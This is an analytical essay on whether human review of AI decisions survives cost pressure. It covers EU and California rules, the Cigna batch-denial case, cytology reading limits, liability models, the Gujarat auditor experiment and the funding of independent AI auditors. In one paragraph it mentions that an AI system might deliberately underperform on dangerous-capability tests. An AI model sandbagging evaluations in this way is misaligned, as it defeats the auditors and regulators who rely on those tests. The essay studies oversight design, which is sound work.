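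A veto over routine claims wouldn't give the public much influence anyway. Twenty reviewers could delay some payments, but they wouldn't decide how the insurer treats its customers. If the aim is to keep people in control, human judgement matters more in a few large decisions, such as which kinds of claims the AI system should refuse or whether to release a more powerful system. That aim is also a reason to spread the power widely, as juries do, since a small group of professional reviewers could look after its own interests.

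### How much human review each argument supports

| Argument | Human review it supports |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | High-loss cases, plus unpredictable spot checks against manipulation |
| Reference judgements | A random sample, repeated as the AI system or its work changes |
| Accountability | Contested cases, and high-loss cases where a reviewer has the time and power to refuse |
| Skill | Enough cases for regular practice, which can be finished ones |
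| Human influence | A small number of decisions that set an organisation's direction |
| Income | None that isn't useful for another reason |

These amounts can still add up to a lot of work. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year might need careful judgements on a sample of 1,200, hearings for 2,000 disputed claims and human checks on 3,000 where an error would be very costly. If none overlap, that is 6,200 claims, or about 6% of the total. Many of them would take longer to review than an ordinary claim.

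Checking every item makes sense where any single error could be disastrous, or until an organisation knows a new AI system's error rate. None of these arguments justifies paying a person to check each routine claim when the error rate is already well measured.

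## Can the law keep human review in place, and is the review then genuine?

A legislature can require a person to check decisions that an organisation would rather leave to a machine. The organisation then can't do without a human reviewer, but it will still want to spend as little as possible on one.

In the earlier example, a careful human check cost the insurer $30 per claim and saved it only $22.40 in losses of its own, so the insurer dropped the reviewer. Suppose a new law requires a person to approve every decision. The insurer can pay $30 for careful reading, or perhaps 50 cents for someone to glance at the screen and click. Careful reading costs $29.50 more and still saves only $22.40, so the insurer chooses the click. It now has a reviewer in name only, and claimants are no safer. To protect them, the law has to ban approval without reading in a way that lets outsiders detect violations,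 make clicking cost at least as much as reading, or make the insurer bear more of the harm.

### Two European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

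These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a daily limit on decisions. An employer could give a trained recruiter a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and then send her 400 AI rejections a day to approve. Whether that breaks the law depends on what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that it is still hard to define effective oversight, or enough awareness of one's own bias, and that tests of compliance will probably be complex.

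Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is the closest the article comes to requiring independent verification. However, lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

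These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, as Leaseurope (2026) reports, to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The European Commission had found that countries were late in naming the authorities to enforce the Act, and that technical standards and guidance were missing. Those standards might have included a workable test of effective oversight.

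Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

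European data protection authorities say in their guidance that an organisation can't get around the word "solely" by adding a person who just clicks to approve. They require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and they tell organisations to record how far people were involved. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A court can therefore examine how much the score determined the result, even when someone at the lender signed off on it. To do so, it would need to know how often the lender's staff departed from the score.

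### Doctors who must sign denials

Many US states already required a doctor to review a health insurer's medical denials before AI became common. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described how doctors at the insurer Cigna carried out such reviews in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's software flagged claims for treatments that were not on the company's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

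That is about 100 hours of doctors' time. If a proper review took five minutes, that would be enough for 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. Doctors may have opened some files, but they can't have opened many.

Cigna disputed the account. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients could still receive the bill. Some of them sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue, partly because a plan's wording gave decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. The judge decided only whether the allegations could support a claim and made no finding on how the doctors had worked.

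Newer state laws describe the review in more detail. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Regulators may inspect the insurer's AI tools. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to personally review each such denial, using independent medical judgement. California has also applied the idea to treatment. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026) reports that a state law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

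A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial would plainly break the California and Arizona rules, since nobody can consider a clinical history that fast. If the doctor spent 60 seconds, a breach would be much harder to prove, because neither law sets a minimum time. But both laws require a person to make the decision to deny, and insurers have less reason to check denials carefully than approvals.

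### California's law on firing by AI

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

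The reviewer may consult personnel files, the employee's work or witnesses, or she may rely on the same data the system used. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner misses a tenth of the parcels a worker handles, and the system recommends firing him for slowness. A reviewer who looks only at the scanner's log will confirm the recommendation in good faith within seconds.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis published by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version required an independent investigation whenever an employer used the system's output to help make such a decision. The final law requires corroboration only when the employer "primarily" relies on the output, and as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes, it doesn't define the word. An employer could therefore avoid the duty by claiming that the manager mainly used her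 own judgement. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages, and that the Labor Commissioner may now enforce the law but no longer has to.

The employer must tell the employee in writing that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. That statement is easy to write, but the law also shifts the burden of proof. In a legal action over the review, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not primarily rely on the system. The employer therefore has a reason to record what the reviewer consulted.

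The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $100 of a manager's time and a signature costs $5, the employer saves $95 each time a manager signs without reviewing. The $500 alone would deter the employer only if at least 19% of skipped reviews led to a penalty. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would make skipping reviews riskier.

| Rule | Who must review | What the reviewer must do | How compliance is shown |
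|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Trained people with authority | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Mostly the system's design and documentation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone who can change the decision | Consider it meaningfully | Records of how far people were involved |
| California and Arizona laws on medical denials | A doctor or, in California, another competent clinician | Judge the individual patient's case | Regulators' inspections |
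| SB 947 | Any human | Corroborate the output | A notice to the employee, and proof if there is a dispute |

These rules would catch the most obvious cases of review in name only, but none requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers find. A reviewer with the right qualifications and well-kept records could miss nearly all the errors without breaking any rule in the table. Regulators could require sentinel tasks and ask for the results, which would be harder to fake than a signature.

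### Green's objection, and a defence of mandates

The scholar Ben Green doubts that better drafting would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what they ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overruling it only when it is wrong. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let officials and software companies shift the blame to the front-line worker who signs off. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

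The problem Naito raises in his first criticism gets worse as the volume of work grows. He calculates that if reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed staff delays overload by only 2.6 years. An organisation could comply in good faith when a mandate takes effect and soon afterwards be reviewing in name only.

A defender can reply that mandates are meant to give people someone to appeal to, as well as to catch errors. Under SB 947, a dismissed worker learns that an automated system drove the decision, gets a person to contact, and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. Without the law she might never know there was anything to challenge. A lawyer can ask even a nominal reviewer what she read. In the Cigna case, patients based part of their legal argument on the promise that a medical director would decide.

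This defence is sound for people who challenge decisions, but many don't. According to the ProPublica investigation, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal these denials. Where few people appeal, a mandate does little good unless it improves the first review, so Green's criticisms matter more.

### A limit on reading speed

US regulators have tried a more direct method in screening for cervical cancer. Laboratory workers called cytotechnologists examine smears under a microscope for abnormal cells, and a patient can die if they miss them. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid these workers by the slide and let them rush. Congress responded by passing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

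The resulting rules let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, which works out at 4.8 minutes per slide. People who screen for fewer hours have a proportionately lower limit. The 100-slide figure is a maximum and not a target. A supervisor must set each worker's own limit based on her performance and reassess it at least every six months.

A senior colleague must also rescreen at least 10% of the slides each worker reported as negative, including some chosen at random and some from high-risk patients. The laboratory can't report those results until the rescreening is finished. When the laboratory finds a serious abnormality, it must recheck the patient's negative slides from the previous five years.

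Rescreening a tenth of the negatives can't catch most of the misses. Suppose a worker reports 20,000 negative slides a year and 40 of them contain something she overlooked. The 2,000 rescreened slides will include about 4 of the 40. That is too few to measure her detection rate precisely, though rescreening might reveal a worker who had stopped looking.

The daily limit changes the employer's incentives more than a mandate alone does. If the law let a claims reviewer handle only 48 decisions in eight hours, the insurer would have to pay for ten minutes on each one whether she read it or not. The insurer would save no money if she clicked through decisions without reading them, so it would have no reason to hurry her. She could still click through them and spend the rest of the day on her phone, so the limit has to be combined with the rescreening.

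The limit stayed in place when machines began to assist with screening, but it came to allow more slides a day. In 2003 regulators approved an imaging system that scans each slide and directs the cytotechnologist to the 22 areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If those look normal, she doesn't have to examine the rest. Federal guidance later counted a slide examined only in this way as half a slide, so she could examine 200 in a day, at 2.4 minutes each. The American Society of Cytopathology thought this too fast and recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 machine-assisted slides per person per day. A limit on claims could loosen in the same way if regulators counted a file with an AI summary as half a file.

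The limit also didn't guarantee anyone a job, since it protected the time spent on each slide but not the number of slides. Doctors began testing women less often and testing for the virus that causes most cervical cancers, so laboratories had fewer smears and needed fewer people to read them. The imaging system also let each person read more smears. It is hard to say how much of the decline in jobs was due to automation.

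### Making someone pay for errors

Liability law makes an organisation pay for the harm its errors cause, though it doesn't prescribe a review. Having to pay raises the loss in the replacement rule. It also gives the organisation a reason to want real checking, because signing off without checking doesn't prevent any harm.

If claimants in the running example always recovered the $6,000 that a wrong decision costs them, the $30 human check would be worth $56 to the insurer, which would pay for it. But if fewer than about 23% of them recovered that money, the insurer would still drop the reviewer. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal, and at that rate liability would barely affect whether the insurer kept the reviewer.

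The law must also decide whether the organisation using the AI or the company that built it should pay. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that chooses an AI system's accuracy and price, and a user who acts on its predictions. A wrong decision harms someone else. By making an effort, the user can learn something the AI doesn't know, such as whether a treatment would benefit a particular patient, and so avoid some of the harm. If effort costs her *e*²/2, as in the earlier examples, the model implies that she chooses

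*e* = *α* × *p̂* × *K*.

*α* is the user's share of the liability, *p̂* is the error rate she believes the AI has, and *K* is the harm that full effort would prevent when the AI is wrong. Suppose *K* is 8 and the AI is wrong 10% of the time. A user who bears all the liability and knows the error rate chooses an effort of 0.8, which is also best for society. If she believes the error rate is 5%, her effort falls to 0.4. If the manufacturer then takes on half of the liability and the AI stays the same, her effort falls to 0.2.

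Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that users should bear all the liability if they judge the AI correctly. They will then pay more for a more accurate system, which gives the manufacturer a reason to build one. If users overrate the AI, it can be better to make the manufacturer bear part of the liability. In some cases the manufacturer had been making the AI more accurate than was worthwhile, because users overvalued the improvement. Sharing the liability leads it to offer a less accurate system, and users then try harder. But bearing less of the liability also gives users less reason to try, so their effort could rise or fall overall.

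De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that buyers can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. A developer that bears no liability then has no reason to invest, since it can't charge more for an improvement buyers can't see. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but weakens the user's reason to check. If buyers could observe accuracy, De Chiara and colleagues would also make the user liable, so the two papers differ mainly in what they assume buyers know.

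The user in the paper's model is an expert, such as a surgeon or a lawyer, deciding whether to take a risky step that an AI recommends. She can pay to check whether the recommendation is a hallucination, though the check sometimes misses one. If she is liable, she won't take the step when the AI is poor. With a better AI, she checks its advice before acting, and with a very good one she acts without checking. The paper's formulas, with the values from its numerical illustration, imply that she stops checking once the AI is right about 95% of the time. Tripling the damages would move that point to about 99%. If the developer is liable instead, she never checks, because the damage to her own reputation is too small to worry her.

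Liability can therefore delay the end of human checking but can't prevent it if AI keeps improving. De Chiara and colleagues accept this outcome, because in their model a liable user stops checking only when it costs more than the harm it prevents. They would make users liable while human checking is still valuable, and developers liable once the AI is good enough not to need it.

Both papers are theoretical, and both assume that whoever is liable can pay. They also treat the user as one person who checks the output and bears the damages. At an insurer, the company pays the damages while an employee reads the claims, so liability gives the company a reason to want careful reading but doesn't motivate the employee.

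De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that combines liability with a duty to check. The user is liable unless she checked the AI's recommendation, in which case the developer is liable. This rule produces more checking than either of the simpler rules, but some of it is done only to escape liability. If a court can verify that she checked but not what she found, and she cares little about her reputation, she may check, find a hallucination and go ahead anyway.

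## Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

A legal duty to check has less effect if the organisation can pick a reviewer who reports few problems. Suppose an insurer hires an outside firm to check its AI system's refusals of claims, and the firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from the contract. The insurer has little reason to want wrongful refusals reported, since it keeps the money if nobody complains. If reporting all of them would raise the firm's chance of losing next year's contract from 10% to 40%, doing so would cost the firm $90,000 in expected profit. The firm has this incentive to be lenient as long as the insurer is free to hire someone else, even if the insurer never asks for a lenient report or ties the fee to the result.

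A firm in that position isn't independent, because it gains from approving the work. An employee faces similar pressure if she checks the figures of the manager who decides on her promotion. The conflict is smaller when the firm checks approvals, because the insurer would welcome a strict reviewer there.

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict when they charge the companies whose debt they rate. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by two agencies, one of which charged the companies and the other investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront. A company could then no longer withhold the fee if it disliked the rating, but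 it could still take its next bond to another agency.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough remedy in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, auditors already had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

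But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement, which changed four things:

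- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

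Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old arrangement. Auditors there had reported 93% of readings for particles in chimney gases as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
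| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants in the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times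 the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The estimated reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, though they believe those extreme readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new arrangement started receiving it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors might take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody re-checked it. Re-checks would have less effect if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more business. A randomly assigned auditor can't take proper measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

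The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. The setting was also favourable, because the regulator wanted accurate reports. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes in advance and was part of the study team.

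### What carries over to checking AI

A regulator could assign claims reviewers at random and pay them from a pool, much as the researchers did with pollution auditors. Re-checking is harder to copy, even though a claim file or a code change stays the same after the first review and a second reviewer can examine exactly what the first one saw. The colleges that re-checked the auditors measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so their readings were a fair standard for the auditors' readings.

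Many judgements about AI, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release, have no equivalent of a second reading. Even when a second person can repeat a judgement, the two may disagree, as the separate committees at NeurIPS did. If a reviewer's pay depended on matching an unreliable second opinion, she would often lose money despite careful work and would have a reason to guess what the second reviewer would say. Sentinel tasks avoid this problem because the employer knows the right answer, but they can only test for errors that someone knows how to plant.

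AI systems also change quickly. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from the policy group Fathom, points out that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. A re-check ten days later might therefore examine a different system, unless the company has kept the old version. Advance notice also weakens audits. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI system might similarly underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities. It recommends that auditors work in a test environment that the company can't observe or influence.

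Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The organisations these people work for specialise in different risks, so a random draw could send an expert on biological weapons to investigate deceptive behaviour. A regulator could draw separately for each specialism, but some specialisms would have very few auditors to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they first have to learn a client's business, and this would suit audits of AI companies too.

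Re-checking an audit of an AI company would also cost far more than re-measuring waste water. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body could have a second auditor, given the same access, repeat an audit. If an audit costs $1 million and the body repeats one in five, re-checking adds an average of $200,000 to the cost of each audit. The Gujarat method suits the insurer's reviews better, because the claims are numerous and similar, and a second opinion on one costs perhaps $60.

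### Standards and laws for AI auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard says that an evaluator's payment should not depend on the findings and that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, such as financial dependence on the company. It also calls for evaluators to choose their own methods. Bodkin and colleagues write that it covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the source code, the development process or the staff.

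Even with a standard for evaluators, an AI company could still choose which ones to invite. Paying evaluators from an outside pool would protect their income, but they would still need the company to give them access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could end the relationship.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, to AAL-4, which would have to withstand determined cheating by a well-resourced company. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay. At those levels, several accredited auditors would audit the company for years, and an oversight body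 would see their full reports and could inspect the audit itself.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 currently very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, mainly because detecting deception is technically hard. Outside payment doesn't require solving that problem. Gujarat used ordinary measurements and a central fund so that plants no longer paid their auditors directly, and an AI regulator could do the same for an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

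A central fund is more useful because there are so few AI companies. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if more than 10% or 15% of its fees come from one client. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% from each, so a specialist in frontier AI would struggle to stay under the limit. If the fund paid all five fees, no single company could take away a fifth of the auditor's income.

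A new California law on AI auditors lets companies pay the auditors who assess them. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a status called independent verification organisation for auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The agency must also take conflicts of interest into account when it writes procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's status.

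*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment. The law's safeguards resemble those in Gujarat before the experiment, when an auditor could lose certification for a false report but still relied on the plant for business. Gujarat made the audit compulsory, but SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verifier, so a company that dislikes its verifier can choose another or go without one.

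Earlier versions of the bill would have given companies more reason to seek approval. Under one version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its system was certified when the harm occurred, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Legislators also removed a condition that the law would operate only if another bill, AB 1405, passed.

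The definition of an audit also changed. In an earlier version, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an audit could verify whether an AI system complied with state law or assess it against an advanced safety standard. The final definition refers to the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance. An auditor could examine the insurer's controls by confirming that a person reviews each refusal, without measuring how many wrongful refusals the reviewers catch.

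Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal, co-written by their co-author Gillian Hadfield, for governments to require AI companies to have a government-licensed private regulator verify their compliance. If companies could choose among the licensed regulators, each regulator would have a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals, and the government would have to re-check the regulators' work to prevent this.

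The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would have much closer contact with a company than Gujarat's auditors, who spent about three days a year at each plant. Because the promises are voluntary, an evaluator needs the company's continuing permission to stay, whoever pays her. Long contact can also weaken her independence. Duflo and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that auditors can stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Bodkin and colleagues recommend periodically rotating the auditors who examine each team's work. But Gujarat's old rules also required rotation, and they didn't prevent false reports.

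| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant, or the regulator by withdrawing certification | In force when the experiment began |
| Gujarat, new arrangement | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant | Experiment in 2009 and 2010 |
| AEF-1 | Usually the AI company | Usually the company or a charity | The company, by refusing access | Voluntary standard |
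| AAL-3 | Not specified | Anyone except the company | An oversight body, by withdrawing accreditation | Proposal |
| SB 813 | The company, if it wants a verifier | The company may pay | The company, or the state by withdrawing the verifier's status | Signed, with requirements due by January 2028 |

### Auditors who automate their own work

None of these arrangements guarantees that a person does the checking. The pay formula in Gujarat rewarded readings that matched the colleges', so an auditor with a reliable automatic sensor would have earned as much as one who took every sample by hand.

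SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether a verifier employs or engages people with enough technical expertise. Applicants must also describe the technologies and methods they propose to use. But the law doesn't require those people to do any set share of the checking themselves, so a verifier could employ ten experts and have an AI system carry out nearly all of its assessments. The AEF-1 terms that Brundage and Bodkin describe concern independence, access and disclosure, and none limits automation.

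Brundage and colleagues encourage auditors to automate their procedures wherever this is feasible and appropriate, because automated tests are more consistent and can monitor a system that changes every day. They also want others to be able to inspect the automated methods, and they expect auditors to interview staff and keep looking for new weaknesses in less structured ways. Comprehension audits are stricter about automation. Auditors may use AI to prepare, but they must ask the questions and grade the answers from their own understanding.

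An independent auditor has much the same reason to automate as the insurer. Suppose she receives a fixed fee of $1 million and spends $700,000 of it on staff. If software replaces half of that work for $50,000, her profit doubles from $300,000 to $600,000. Random assignment doesn't discourage this, because her next assignment doesn't depend on how many people she employs. Re-checks would discourage it only if the software made more mistakes that re-checkers could detect than the staff did.

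Automation can also undo some of the independence that outside payment creates. Models from the same company tend to share mistakes, so an auditor who uses an AI company's own model to examine that company's work might miss the same errors the company missed, even if it has no influence over her pay.

A fund that wants human judgement has to specify it in the contract. For example, it could require two people to examine a random sample without seeing any machine verdict and to explain their conclusions to the re-checkers. It could also set a minimum time for each item, much as US rules limit how many cervical smears one person may examine in a day. Auditors could still automate the rest, and the human sample would help show whether the automated work was reliable.

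### Fee, levy, insurer or public budget

Fees from the company under review are the easiest to arrange, because the company has the money and may want the reviewer's approval. A multi-year contract that the company can't cancel would reduce the pressure on the reviewer to please it, but that pressure would return as the renewal approached. Charities pay for much of the independent evaluation of AI, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this support unpredictable and too small for the growing demand.

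The same article proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. No single company could then punish an auditor by withholding a fee. But if the companies also controlled the fund, they might collectively favor lenient auditors. If the scheme were voluntary, any company could also stop contributing.

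A regulator could choose the reviewers and pay them from a compulsory levy, so that companies couldn't withdraw their money. The earlier reference sample cost an insurer with a million claims a year about 22 cents per claim. If the regulator collected that amount from every large insurer, the insurers would probably pass it on to their customers, who would hardly notice it.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers and regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that covers an AI company's liability loses money when it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to want an honest audit. But it cares only about losses it covers. If an AI failure does $50 million of harm and the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer has little financial reason to prevent the other $40 million. The insurer also has to compete for the company's business, and a rival might win that business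 by demanding a less thorough audit. Some insurers want to exclude AI risks altogether, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow this.

Governments can pay for checks on harms that nobody insures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Public funding makes auditors financially independent of the company they audit but dependent on politicians, who can cut the budget or press for a convenient result. Governments also struggle to match the salaries that AI companies offer. Brundage and colleagues suggest a private non-profit body that could pay more than the government does and could remove an auditor's accreditation, but would need government approval for its standards. It would have several sources of funding, to make it harder for any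 one interest to control.

"Would Paying Humans to Verify AI Output Survive the Pressure to Automate Review?" doesn't recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors with money that doesn't come directly from the plants they audit. But the researchers raised that money themselves for a two-year study, so the experiment can't show whether companies would accept a permanent levy or whether a legislature would keep paying.

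An independent payer could still make a large difference to human review, because it can count losses that the insurer ignores. A regulator spending a levy on behalf of everyone affected would buy the $30 human check that the insurer dropped earlier, because the check prevented $56 of expected harm in total. If the share of claims still wrong after machine review fell by half, the check would prevent only $28 of harm, and by the same rule the regulator would stop paying for it too.
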